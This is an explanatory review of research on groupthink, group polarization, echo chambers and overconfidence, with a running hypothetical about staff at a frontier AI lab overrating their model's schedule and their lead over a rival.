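# Groupthink and overconfidence in AI labs and state AI programs

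## What is groupthink, and what would it mean for an AI program to overrate its prospects?

Groupthink is a hypothesis in social psychology that close-knit groups of able people can make bad decisions because their members value agreement so highly that they stop weighing the alternatives. The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word in 1952. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale University, built a theory around it in the early 1970s to explain a run of failures in American foreign policy, including the Bay of Pigs landing by anti-Castro exiles in Cuba. Managers, journalists and politicians have since applied the theory to nearly every kind of collective mistake, but researchers still dispute how much of it is true.

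The hypothesis matters for AI because a few organizations make very large decisions based on their own forecasts. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They must judge when their next model will be ready, whether its safeguards will hold and whether a competitor will get there first. A state AI program, which a government directs, funds or steers for strategic ends, must make similar judgments about other countries. An organization that overrates its prospects may enter a race it cannot win or rely on precautions that do not work.

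A frontier lab might ask ten of its staff to assess whether it will finish its next model before its closest rival. They might conclude that their lab needs nine more months and the rival needs twelve. That forecast may be too optimistic, and if it is, the way the ten interacted may or may not have contributed to the error.

### How Janis thought it happens

In his 1972 book, Janis defined groupthink as a way of thinking that people fall into when they are deeply involved in a cohesive group and the "members' strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action" (quoted in Choi and Kim, 1999, *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*). Unanimity alone is not groupthink. The ten reviewers may all say nine months because the evidence supports that estimate.

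Cohesiveness is the strength of the members' attachment to a group, through liking, pride in it or commitment to its task. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of the 1971 magazine article that introduced the theory, Janis accepted that people who feel secure in a group have less reason to fear punishment for speaking out, and so might be expected to argue more freely. But he argued that a different kind of conformity grows with cohesiveness, in which members adopt the group's norms as their own and then suppress their doubts without intending to. In the lab, one engineer has watched two earlier training runs take far longer than planned. She does not fear for her job, but she likes her colleagues and wants the project to succeed, and by the time of the meeting she has half persuaded herself that her worry is overblown. Janis thought the underlying motive was mutual support, as people who share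 responsibility for a grave decision help one another to stay calm and think well of themselves.

*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), a critical review by a management scholar, describes cohesiveness as necessary but not sufficient for groupthink in Janis's scheme, and sorts the other antecedents into structural faults and situational pressures. The structural faults are insulation (a lack of contact with informed outsiders who could contradict the group), a leader who pushes a preferred answer, no set method for judging options, and members who share one background and outlook. The situational pressures are sources of stress: members face an outside threat and see little hope of a better plan than the leader's, or their confidence is low after recent failures, or the task looks too hard, or every option seems morally wrong. The lab's review could easily combine several of these. The ten work under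 strict secrecy, the director opens the meeting by saying that nine months sounds right, nobody has compared the plan with past schedules, and the rival has just released a strong model. Aldag points out that Janis intended the theory for tense decisions of this sort, not for routine ones.

According to the theory, such conditions give rise to eight symptoms, which Janis came to arrange in three groups.

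| Group of symptoms | Symptom | What it would look like in the lab's review |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating the group | Illusion of invulnerability | The ten assume they will get through delays that would stop other labs |
| | Belief in the group's inherent morality | Because theirs is the responsible lab, nobody asks what harm hurrying might do |
| Closed-mindedness | Collective rationalization | The ten agree that each earlier overrun had a special cause |
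| | Stereotypes of outsiders | The ten dismiss the rival's engineers as second-rate |
| Pressure toward uniformity | Self-censorship | The engineer withholds her doubt because she expects the others to disapprove of it |
| | Illusion of unanimity | The others take her silence for agreement |
| | Direct pressure on dissenters | When a colleague does object, someone asks whether he still believes in the project |
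| | Self-appointed "mindguards" | A manager keeps an outsider's gloomier estimate away from the team |

A group with these symptoms makes bad decisions in recognizable ways. It considers few options, often only two, and does not re-examine the risks of the one it first preferred or the merits of those it rejected. It consults few experts, even within its own organization, focuses on the facts that favour its plan, and prepares nothing in case the plan fails. The ten reviewers would argue about whether the schedule should be nine months or ten, and never consider a slower one with more testing. They would not ask the purchasing department whether the chips will arrive on time.

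Choi and Kim stress that the last link, from a poor decision process to a bad outcome, is only probabilistic, because luck and other factors also affect the outcome. A careless forecast may still turn out well if, for example, the rival has a failed training run of its own. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, call the evidence for the whole causal chain equivocal.

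Definitions of groupthink also differ in how many signs a group must show. In a 1989 passage that Aldag quotes, Janis required practically all of the symptoms, together with the antecedent conditions and the expected faults in decision-making. Turner and Pratkanis describe a looser, "additive" reading, in which groupthink grows more pronounced as more of the antecedents are present. Everyday usage is looser still, and can cover any group process that precedes a bad decision. Aldag objects that this makes the theory true by definition, because no failure could count against it. By Janis's standard, a lab with proud staff and a domineering chief executive meets only two of many criteria, which is enough to justify looking further but not to conclude that groupthink is present.

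### Group polarization, pluralistic ignorance and echo chambers

Several other group phenomena could yield the same over-optimistic forecast, and writers often run them together with groupthink.

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to move a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned. Suppose the lab's official plan allows eleven months, and the ten members lean toward optimism, privately guessing ten months on average. After an hour's discussion, they settle on nine months. The group has polarized, even if nobody held back a doubt. Groupthink, by contrast, is a failure to appraise the options, and it can leave the average unchanged. The two may still occur together, and Choi and Kim report that some researchers have proposed polarization as one of the mechanisms behind groupthink.

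Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about what other people think. The psychologist Richard Schanck wrote about it in 1932, four decades before Janis's book. Members who disagree with the favoured plan each believe they are alone, so they say nothing. If six of the ten reviewers privately expect the model to take a year rather than the promised nine months, each of the six may take the others' silence for agreement. The Abilene paradox is the extreme case, in which everyone privately disagrees with the plan but goes along with it. The management scholar Jerry Harvey introduced it in 1974 with the story of a Texas family that drove to Abilene for a bad dinner because each of them thought the others wanted to go. In the lab's version, all ten reviewers sign the nine-month promise even though they all consider it unwise.

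In both of these cases, members keep their private judgment, and a secret ballot would reveal it. In full groupthink, their private judgment has changed too, and they would answer nine months even on a secret ballot. The boundary is not clear, though, because Janis's list of symptoms includes self-censorship and the illusion of unanimity, which together come very close to what Schanck described.

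An echo chamber depends on whom people trust, and it can form long before any meeting. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes it from an epistemic bubble, in which relevant voices are missing, often by accident, because people get their information from friends and colleagues who resemble them. In an echo chamber, members have also learned to distrust outsiders as such, and must share that distrust to belong. The ten reviewers are in a bubble if none of them talks to anyone who knows how the rival is progressing. A reliable report that the rival has finished its main training run would then change their minds. They are in an echo chamber if they have come to regard outside forecasters as ignorant or hostile. The report may then have no effect, or may even harden their view, because it is exactly what they expected critics to say. Of the features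 Janis describes, insulation resembles the bubble and stereotyping of outsiders resembles the echo chamber. Neither structure requires a decision under stress or a member who keeps a doubt private.

Nguyen adds a reason why agreement can mislead even when nobody stays silent. Someone who trusts a circle of peers because they all favour a particular diet learns very little from their agreement about it, because the way he chose them guaranteed it. The same problem arises if the lab drew its reviewers from people who joined because they expected it to win. Ten confident votes from those reviewers should count for much less than ten from people picked on other grounds.

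### Three ways of being overconfident

*The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a 2008 article by Moore and Healy, separates overconfidence into three errors that earlier research had tended to treat as interchangeable.

Overestimation means rating one's own performance or chance of success too highly. Their example is a student who believes he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly when he got three. The ten reviewers overestimate their lab if they expect the model to take nine months and it takes twelve. They can also overestimate their safeguards, for instance by believing that their filters will stop 95 of every 100 attempts to misuse the model when the true figure is 80.

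Overplacement means rating oneself too high relative to rivals. Moore and Healy measure it by taking the gap a person believes in and subtracting the gap that really exists:

overplacement = (expected own score − expected score of the other) − (actual own score − actual score of the other)

The ten expected a lead of three months. If their lab finishes in twelve months and the rival in thirteen, the true lead is one month, and they have overplaced their lab by two months. If both labs instead finish three months later than forecast, the lead is still three months, so the ten have overestimated their lab but not overplaced it. Because overplacement is the expected lead minus the true lead, a lab that believes it is ahead does not overplace itself if its lead is as large as it believes.

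Overprecision means being surer of an estimate than its accuracy warrants. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% certain contains the right answer. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, such ranges contain the answer less than half the time. The ten might say they are 90% sure that the model will take between eight and ten months, and 95% sure that they will beat the rival. One miss would be weak evidence of overprecision, because even an ideal forecaster misses one in ten 90% ranges. Checking their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen, takes a series of forecasts. A lab that is too certain it is losing is also overprecise.

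These errors can go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy gave 82 Carnegie Mellon University students 18 quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, the students averaged 0.71 correct answers but believed they had 1.50. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and believed they had 8.64. Yet they thought they had done worse than others on the hard quizzes and better than others on the easy ones, by more than the scores justified.

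Moore and Healy's explanation relies on imperfect information, not vanity. People know less about others' performance than about their own, and the weaker their information, the closer they stay to what they expected beforehand. Their estimate is w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × new evidence, where the weight w lies between zero and one and is larger when the new evidence is weaker. Suppose the ten began by assuming that any lab needs nine months for such a model. Early results at their own lab now suggest thirteen, which is correct for both labs. They give the assumption and the evidence equal weight for their own lab and forecast eleven months. Their results are weaker evidence about the rival, so they give the assumption three-quarters of the weight in that forecast and arrive at ten months. They are two months too optimistic about their own schedule and wrongly believe that they are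 a month behind the rival.

Taking a trivia quiz is very different from training an AI model, and the experiment measured what individuals believed just before and after a short task, with no group discussion. But frontier AI work is hard, so the result is a reason not to assume that a lab with an unrealistic schedule also exaggerates its lead.

### An error in belief, and a group process behind it

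The claim that groupthink has made an AI program overrate its prospects needs separate evidence that the program overrates them and that groupthink is the cause.

One claim is that the group's belief was wrong. A confident group need not be overconfident. If the events it considers 90% likely happen nine times in ten, its confidence is justified, however much its members agree with one another. Janis wrote that not all cohesive groups suffer from groupthink, and that high morale can help members to act. Failure does not prove overconfidence either, since a group that gives itself a 70% chance should expect to fail three times in ten. The group must also actually hold the belief. The date a company gives investors, or a minister gives parliament, may be much more optimistic than the one in the internal plan.

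The other claim is that a group process caused the error. The nine-month forecast could have come instead from sparse information, as in the arithmetic above, from panel members who were optimists before they met, or from faulty data that a careful group would also have believed. To blame groupthink, an investigator would have to find doubts or contrary evidence available to the team, show that the wish for agreement kept the team from weighing them, and give some reason to think the forecast would otherwise have been better. The useful records would be the ten members' private estimates from before the meeting, notes of whether anyone mentioned the earlier overruns, and a forecast by comparable people working separately. If the private estimates averaged twelve months and the meeting produced nine, the discussion is a likely cause. If they already averaged nine, the meeting did not create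 the error, though months of working together may have.

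## How well has Janis's theory survived testing?

Janis relied on case studies, but studying one failed forecast seldom reveals how the same group would have decided under a different leader or with fewer friends in it. Experimenters can compare many groups while changing one condition at a time, but other researchers were slow to test the theory this way. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years. None confirmed the whole theory, though several supported part of it. Cohesiveness, which Janis considered central, was among the parts with the weakest support.

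### Directive leaders and groups of friends

In 1977, Matie Flowers asked groups of four students to act as the administrators of a school in crisis. Some groups were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained the leaders either to invite ideas or to press for their own solution. She gave each member some facts that the others lacked, and an observer counted how many they shared. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) report in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* that groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and shared fewer facts. Friendship had no effect, although Janis's theory predicts that friends under a directive leader will do worst.

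Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment had a similar design, with student groups deciding which employees a company should lay off. Her cohesive groups had worked together in class for 15 weeks. Directive leaders again reduced the number of solutions, and cohesiveness again did no harm. The cohesive groups shared more information than the groups of strangers, the opposite of what Janis expected. Esser's 1998 review of the research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, adds that members tended to accept a directive leader's solution while privately agreeing with it less. This was outward compliance rather than full groupthink.

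Researchers often cite a third experiment as partial support for Janis. In *Effects of Cohesiveness and Problem-Solving Procedures on Group Decision Making*, Callaway and Esser (1984) gave groups a task called Lost at Sea, in which members rank the items left after a ship fire by their value for survival. The experimenters could score each answer against a ranking by experts. They told some groups that their members were compatible and others that they were not, and instructed some to consider every alternative fully. Neither what groups were told about compatibility nor the instructions affected the quality of the rankings. When Callaway and Esser instead sorted the groups by how cohesive members said they were, moderately cohesive groups did best, and highly cohesive groups without the instructions tended to do worst and disagree least.

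That second analysis is weaker evidence than the first, because the experimenters no longer controlled which groups were cohesive. Members may call a group close-knit because its discussion went smoothly. The pattern also did not appear on a second task, a puzzle about horse trading, though the puzzle's single correct answer may have been too obvious for groupthink to occur.

*Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen et al., 1994) pooled nine laboratory studies and found no significant overall effect of cohesiveness on the quality of decisions. More cohesive groups made worse decisions when they had a directive leader or were larger. Mutual liking did more harm than commitment to the task or pride in the group. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, a lab whose staff share a strong belief in its mission has the less harmful kind of cohesiveness. But the evidence is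 tentative because it comes from comparisons between a few small studies of students.

The evidence that directive leaders contribute to groupthink is more consistent. Esser lists four experiments that support the link and a fifth with mixed results. Ahlfinger and Esser, in *Testing the groupthink model*, measured the full range of symptoms and found more of them in groups whose leaders promoted their own solution. Those groups also discussed fewer facts and finished sooner. Filling a group with people prone to conform made no difference.

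Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, object that this result is partly true by definition. A leader who promotes one answer and discourages discussion of others has already made the survey of alternatives incomplete, which is one of the defects the theory is supposed to explain. This objection is only partly right, since members could still have volunteered the facts they held. A more serious problem is that these experiments rarely show worse decisions. Flowers did not grade her groups' decisions, and Turner and Pratkanis report that the studies of cohesion and leadership style found no loss of performance. There is good evidence that a directive leader narrows a discussion, but the evidence that the group then chooses badly is weak.

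Researchers have tested insulation far less. Esser found only one laboratory study of it, a 1986 study in which Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari used a questionnaire to measure insulation among student teams in a management simulation. The more insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as the theory predicts. But they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which the theory does not predict.

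### Adding a threat

Turner and colleagues thought that earlier experimenters had failed to create the conditions Janis described. The groups in those experiments had nothing at stake in the imaginary crises they faced, and friends do not necessarily see themselves as a group. In their own experiment, 180 students worked in threes on a case about an assembly line that had fallen behind because one ageing worker could not keep up. To create cohesiveness, they gave some groups name tags with a group name and had them list what they had in common. Other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, they set up a video camera and told the students that recordings of badly functioning groups would be shown in training courses.

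Two raters scored each solution from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers, which the case ruled out, earned 1 point. Removing Joe, the answer people think of most readily, earned 3, and rotating the workers every hour earned 7.

| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesiveness | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesiveness | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups under threat scored poorly, and Turner and colleagues described this as the first experimental link between Janis's conditions and bad decisions. But groups with neither condition scored equally poorly, and groups with only one scored better. This pattern does not fit the idea that each added condition makes decisions worse.

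The symptoms of groupthink also did not appear where the theory predicts. Members of cohesive groups said they were more comfortable raising disagreements than members of other groups. Members under threat were, if anything, less annoyed by dissent. Turner and colleagues suggest that people in the grip of groupthink may not recognize it or admit to it. That is plausible, but it also means that a questionnaire showing no symptoms could never count against the theory. In addition, students' ratings of their groups' cohesiveness did not differ between the supposedly cohesive groups and the others. A follow-up with 72 students found the expected difference on two of three rating scales.

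### Comparing historical decisions

Students solving a case for half an hour are very different from a cabinet or a board of directors, so Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) returned to real decisions and coded them systematically. They used a Q-sort, in which a coder arranges a fixed set of statements about group behavior from least to most characteristic of a particular group. Coders sorted the statements for groups portrayed in various histories, and the researchers compared each arrangement with those that perfect cases of groupthink and careful decision-making would produce.

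Their ten decisions included the seven that Janis had analysed himself, and Esser reports that the coding matched his classification of all seven. The British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fitted the groupthink pattern. Two American rescue operations did not, although Janis had suggested both as likely examples: the recovery of the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and the failed attempt to free the hostages in Iran. A statistical model of the ten cases linked the striving for agreement strongly to structural and procedural faults, but only weakly to cohesiveness and a stressful situation.

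An obvious weakness of these results is that the historians knew how each decision turned out, and Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know of a bad outcome infer a bad process. Historians also disagree about several of the cases. But hindsight cannot fully explain the results, because the two rescues also had embarrassing outcomes and the coders still judged the planning careful. A more serious limit is that ten decisions are very few for testing a model with several causes.

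Clark McCauley had already tried a simpler comparison in 1989. He split the Cuban missile crisis into an early, hasty decision to respond with force and a later, careful choice of a naval blockade, which gave him six cases of groupthink and two without it. All eight groups were cohesive and under threat, so neither condition could explain the difference. McCauley concluded that insulation, a leader who promotes a preferred answer, and members with similar backgrounds predicted groupthink best.

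Aldag and Fuller's tally shows only a small difference between the groupthink cases and the two good decisions. Six antecedents could have distinguished the two sets of cases. They were present 21 times out of a possible 36 in the groupthink cases and 5 times out of 12 in the good decisions. Without Watergate, the only case with all six, the groupthink figure falls to 15 out of 30, or half, compared with about two-fifths for the good decisions.

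### Company teams in a crisis

Choi and Kim tested the theory in business by surveying 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations. Each team agreed on a crisis it had faced within the past year, and its members then separately rated how the team had behaved and how well it had coped. The survey used one question for each of six symptoms. If these formed a single syndrome, a team with one symptom would tend to have the rest. But the answers were only weakly related, with a reliability of 0.25 on a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1.

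The answers fell into two sets. The first, which Choi and Kim called concurrence seeking, contained self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and collective rationalization. It was associated with faulty decision-making, as Janis would expect, but had no clear relation to team performance. The second, which they called group identity, contained the illusions of invulnerability and unanimity and the belief in the group's morality. Teams that scored high on group identity reported fewer faults in their decision-making and better performance, and its correlation with performance was 0.47. To stop one person's general opinion of the team from creating the link, Choi and Kim compared the symptoms that half of each team reported with the performance that the other half reported.

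Choi and Kim advise caution because they identified the two sets only after seeing the data, the group identity scale was unreliable, and members of a team that has come through a crisis may remember it as more united than it was. The wording of the questions is an even stronger reason for caution. Choi and Kim asked members whether they were confident of producing good solutions, agreed completely with the chosen one and thought it ethically right. A competent team could truthfully say yes to all three. The study therefore gives little reason to think that illusions help a team, but strong reason not to treat confidence and agreement as symptoms of groupthink without checking whether they are justified.

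### Should researchers give the theory up?

Aldag and Fuller distinguish a strong and a weak reading of the theory. On the strong reading, the features of groupthink occur together because they share causes, and they follow Janis's causal chain in a fixed order. Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested this whole sequence, and none whose results all fitted it. On the weak reading, a few of the features are enough to count as groupthink. But most groups feel some pressure to agree and some confidence in their decisions, and both can be useful when the majority is right. Finding them in a group that failed does not show that groupthink caused the failure. Aldag and Fuller consider self-censorship and mindguards more distinctive of groupthink.

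Aldag and Fuller also criticize starting from fiascos, because researchers who study only failures cannot learn what distinguishes failures from successes. They compare this approach to judging a football team by the mistakes it avoids, and point out that good groups sometimes achieve more than their best member could alone. They wanted to replace groupthink with a broader model of group problem-solving that covered both good and bad decisions, and by 1998 they were arguing for rejecting groupthink outright.

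Later evidence did not support the strong reading. In his 2022 review, Aldag describes an experiment from 2000 in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Park found significant support for two, significant effects in the opposite direction for seven, and no significant effect for the other 14. He concluded that Janis's predictions were only partly correct, a conclusion Aldag considers far too kind. Aldag also wrote that the shortage of direct tests had, if anything, become more apparent since the 1990s.

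Esser accepts that research has not validated the theory, but argues that the tests were too few and too crude to justify a verdict. Experimenters had no agreed way to make a group cohesive. Some handed out false reports about personalities, and others offered a prize to the best team. Measures of the symptoms were worse. One commercial questionnaire had a separate scale for each symptom, and the reliability of those scales ranged from 0.02 to 0.46. Esser also rejects the demand that every symptom be present, since a group without an opponent has nobody to stereotype and a group with no outside sources of information has little need for a mindguard. He would recognize groupthink by the presence of most of its signs, much as a doctor recognizes a syndrome. He considered the theory valuable because it had prompted research and new ideas.

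Poor measurement can explain why so many experiments found nothing, but it is a less convincing explanation for repeated results in the opposite direction. Leana, Moorhead and Montanari, and Turner and colleagues all found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. Random error would not be expected to produce the same reversal three times. Esser's argument that it was too early to judge the theory is also weaker now, since he made it when the theory was 25 years old.

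### Two attempts at repair

Some researchers have tried to keep the phenomenon while changing its explanation. Turner and Pratkanis regard groupthink as an effort to protect the group's good image. People first come to see themselves as members of the group and want to think well of it. When something then threatens to reveal the group as incompetent, members defend its image, which can take effort away from solving the problem. They may also handicap themselves by accepting conditions they could later blame for a failure.

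This account predicts that a threatened group should decide better if it already has an excuse for failing, because it has less need to protect its image. Janis's original version does not obviously make this prediction. Turner and colleagues tested it with 123 students in another experiment on the assembly-line case. Every group received the treatment meant to create cohesiveness. Some groups faced the threat of the video recording. Others faced the same threat with background music, which the experimenters told them would probably hurt their performance. A sign visible to the camera announced the distraction. In a trial with 40 other groups, the music had not affected the quality of solutions.

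The threatened groups with this excuse made significantly better decisions than the threatened groups without it. Few results in this literature match an advance prediction so closely. On the same account, the ten reviewers at the AI lab would find it easier to forecast a delay if they could blame a late chip delivery than if only their own competence were in question. But this is one experiment with 41 groups, and it cannot separate that account from Esser's simpler explanation that groups decide better when they have a harmless way to cope with stress. The excuse also left nearly all the self-reported symptoms unchanged, so it is unclear what the groups with the excuse did differently in their discussions.

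The social psychologist Robert Baron proposed a different revision of the theory in 2005. He argued that suppressed dissent, polarized judgments and poor decisions are common in ordinary groups, and that Janis was wrong to confine them to very close-knit groups in a crisis. In his view, it is enough for members to identify with the group, have a clear group norm about the matter, and doubt their own ability to judge it. This would explain why groups of strangers in a laboratory can behave as badly as groups of friends. It also fits Ivan Steiner's 1982 observation, mentioned by Turner and colleagues, that the symptoms can arise in many situations without Janis's conditions.

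Baron's version fits the evidence on cohesiveness better than the original does, but it makes the symptoms less informative. If they occur in nearly every group, they must also occur in many groups that decide well. An observer should then expect to find some of them in any AI lab, and would learn little from them about the quality of its forecasts.

### The parts that remain useful

Several of Janis's warnings do not depend on the full syndrome. His warning about leaders who announce their preference has the most consistent experimental support, within the limits already described. His emphasis on methodical procedures also has some support. In a 1978 experiment by John Courtright, cohesive groups disagreed least when he had told them to cooperate and reminded them that time was short, although their solutions were no worse. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori found in 1993 that groups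 made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough. Esser describes a study of the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. Most of Janis's conditions were present, but the researchers found no symptoms of groupthink and credited mainly the jury's methodical way of working.

Some separate evidence links poor decision processes to poor results. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored 19 international crises faced by American presidents between 1947 and 1973. Crises with more faults in the decision process tended to have worse outcomes for American interests and to increase international conflict more. An assessor of an AI program can therefore reasonably ask how many options the group considered, who spoke first and whether anyone consulted outsiders, without first establishing that the group is cohesive or shows Janis's eight symptoms.

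These findings apply less directly to a group carried away by a great opportunity. The political scientist Paul 't Hart called this collective overoptimism and distinguished it from collective avoidance, in which a group under stress shuts out the prospect of failure. Janis had mainly described avoidance, but a lab that believes it is about to win a race may be closer to overoptimism. The experiments on Janis's theory mostly counted facts, options and disagreements, or graded the final decision. They did not measure how well the groups' confidence matched their accuracy.

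## Does discussion within a like-minded group raise confidence more than accuracy?

Other researchers have measured people's confidence before and after discussion and checked whether their answers were correct. Discussion usually makes people more confident. Its effect on accuracy varies much more and depends largely on what the group members know and believe beforehand.

### Surer after talking

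In Heath and Gonzalez (1995), *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, people discussed a choice with others and then made the final decision alone. Some predicted sports results, which let Heath and Gonzalez check their accuracy. Discussion made people more confident in their predictions, but it did not make the predictions more accurate or help people tell which ones were likely to be right. Confidence also rose when people discussed dilemmas about taking risks. Even when everyone else disagreed with them, people often failed to respond to what they heard.

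Opposing arguments did not make people less sure, as they should have if people used discussion to collect information. Heath and Gonzalez concluded that people mainly use it to construct a rationale. Someone who has to explain a choice looks for reasons to support it, and trusts the choice more after finding them. In a preliminary test, people became more confident after building a case for their position without discussing it with anyone. By this account, the manager who presents the lab's nine-month forecast will believe it more firmly after preparing the slides, whatever the audience thinks of it.

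Groups can also become more accurate and still be too sure of themselves. In *Group deliberation*, Jason Collins describes a 1989 experiment by Janet Sniezek and Rebecca Henry in which groups made better estimates than individuals. But the groups also gave narrower ranges, so they remained about as overprecise as individuals. And 98% of the participants believed that their group's judgments were in the top half of all groups for accuracy.

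A group that is too sure of its estimate has little reason to listen to outsiders. In *The Cost of Collaboration* (Minson and Mueller, 2012), people made numerical estimates alone or in pairs, saw estimates by others and could then revise their own. People working alone moved 32.3% of the way toward the outside estimate, while pairs moved only 19.5%. The pairs' greater confidence helped explain the difference, although they were no better than individuals at judging whose estimate was more accurate. Pairs' initial estimates were slightly more accurate, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, this advantage had disappeared after the revisions.

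Critics replied that pairs should give outsiders less weight than individuals should, because a pair's estimate already combines two opinions. If all opinions are equally good, a pair should give a single outsider a third of the weight, and an individual should give half. Pairs actually gave 19.1%, which is 14.2 points too little, and individuals gave 31.6%, which is 18.4 points too little. By this standard, pairs were no more closed to advice than individuals.

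Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that this standard assumes the two partners contribute independent opinions, whereas the partners in their experiment had talked before either settled on an estimate. Their joint estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, compared with 34.4 points for the average of two people who had not spoken. To reach the correct answer, pairs would have had to give a single outsider 52.9% of the weight, not 33.3%, so a pair's estimate deserved about as much weight as one person's. The critics' arithmetic is sound for independent opinions, but these figures suggest that a short conversation can remove most of the value of a second opinion.

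### Forecasts of a group's own work

People commonly underestimate how long their own tasks will take. *Collaborative planning and prediction* (Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, 2005) examined whether groups make the same mistake when they forecast their joint work. Messervey's earlier thesis, *The planning fallacy and group predictions* (2002), describes experiments in which groups completed a puzzle or a take-home assignment. Half the participants wrote down a private prediction before discussion. Participants tended to finish later than they predicted, and discussion made their predictions more optimistic. This happened in the puzzle experiment even though participants knew how long the task had taken before. They could also earn money by finishing quickly, which may itself encourage optimism. A lab racing a rival also has an incentive to finish quickly.

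The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that people who forecast in a group focused on encouraging things, such as their own skill or their teammates' apparent ability. They may also have wanted to seem positive to one another. Buehler and colleagues suggested that organizations might do better to collect individual forecasts and combine them. The thesis and the article come from the same researchers, so they are not two independent confirmations.

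Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003), in *Software Effort Estimation*, found the opposite among software professionals. They asked experts with different backgrounds to estimate the work a project would need, first alone and then in groups. The groups' estimates were less optimistic than the individual ones, probably because each specialist knew of tasks the others had overlooked. The students forecasting their own puzzle had less such knowledge to exchange and more reason to encourage one another.

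### Catching confidence from a colleague

Confidence can also spread without any exchange of arguments. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2021) ran six experiments on overplacement, the tendency to overrate one's performance relative to others. In one, 104 students guessed strangers' personalities from photographs and estimated how well they had done compared with other students at their university. They then worked on a similar task for 15 minutes with a partner they had never met, and afterwards estimated again how their original solo guesses ranked. The correlation between partners' overplacement was −0.12 before they worked together, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.32 afterwards. The researchers had paired the students at random, so the similarity could not have come from students choosing like-minded partners.

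The next experiment gave participants much less contact with a partner. Cheng and colleagues asked 425 people to guess people's weight from photographs and to rank their own accuracy. Most first saw answers that the researchers had invented and attributed to an earlier participant. Her guesses ranked at about the 25th percentile for accuracy, which participants could see. In one version she ranked herself at about the 90th percentile, and in another she ranked herself correctly. On average, participants who saw the overconfident version then ranked themselves 15 percentile points too high, those who saw the realistic version ranked themselves 11 points too low, and those who saw no partner were close to correct.

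Later experiments used the same method to test how far the effect extends. The table compares people exposed to an overconfident partner with those exposed to a realistic one. The final column gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, calculated for the last two rows from the reported means and spreads.

| What Cheng and colleagues tested | People compared | Extra overplacement, in percentile points | Effect size |
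|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure to the partner | 266 | 26.0 | 0.85 |
| Exposure only to someone who had seen the partner | 253 | 8.8 | 0.32 |
| The same kind of task, two to five days later | 200 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| An unrelated word puzzle, two to five days later | 200 | 9.1 | 0.33 |
| A partner from the participant's own university | 125 | 19.5 | 0.7 |
| A partner from a rival university | 123 | 3.5 (could be chance) | 0.1 |

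The last two rows are the most relevant to a close-knit organization. Students at the University of Illinois picked up overconfidence from a fellow student but not from someone at Ohio State University, their football rival. If colleagues in an AI lab respond the same way, they will pick up one another's confidence but not the more modest expectations of people outside. Another experiment showed that justified confidence spreads as easily as unjustified confidence. A low opinion of oneself also spreads, so in principle a few cautious people could make a group more cautious.

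These were brief encounters over trivial tasks, and on most of the tasks people had almost no idea how well they had done. They may reasonably have treated another person's confidence as a clue to how hard the task was. The effect was smaller on the word puzzle, where participants had some idea of their rank. AI researchers know much more about the quality of their own code than these students knew about their guesses, but they may know very little about how their lab compares with a secretive rival.

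### Moving further in the same direction

Political opinions provide the best-known example of group polarization. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). In ten small groups, each from a single city, they discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussions. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Differences of opinion within the groups also shrank.

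Polarization can begin when most members lean the same way, because most of the arguments they can offer then support that side. Members hear new reasons for a view they already held and few against it. They also learn where the others stand, and those who think of themselves as firm supporters may take a more extreme position to avoid seeming half-hearted. Agreement then makes people more confident, and confident people express stronger opinions to the rest of the group.

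Researchers disagree about which of these steps matters most. Heath and Gonzalez found that people responded little to opposing information, so they doubted that exchanging arguments explains much. They also questioned whether earlier researchers should have called their results "shifts" or "polarization", because interaction mostly made people surer of the choice they already favoured.

The Colorado experiment cannot show whether the groups moved closer to the truth. People disagree about civil unions partly because they expect different consequences and partly because they hold different moral values, and there is no outside standard for judging the accuracy of the moral values. Hastie (2016) draws this distinction between consequences and values in discussing group judgment.

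Koriat (2015) used perceptual and general-knowledge questions, which do have right answers, and separated those that most people get right from those that most people get wrong. "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" might be one that most people get wrong. Koriat took pairs of people who had never spoken to each other and adopted the answer of whichever member was more confident. This improved accuracy on the questions most people get right and reduced it on the others. Real discussion strengthened both effects.

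Koriat's result explains why it is hard to say in general whether groups are wiser than individuals. Discussion amplifies the common answer, so it helps when that answer is correct. It is a poor way to forecast when one's own work will be finished, because most people err in the same direction. Discussion could still help the ten reviewers with other questions, such as whether code contains an error that most competent engineers would notice.

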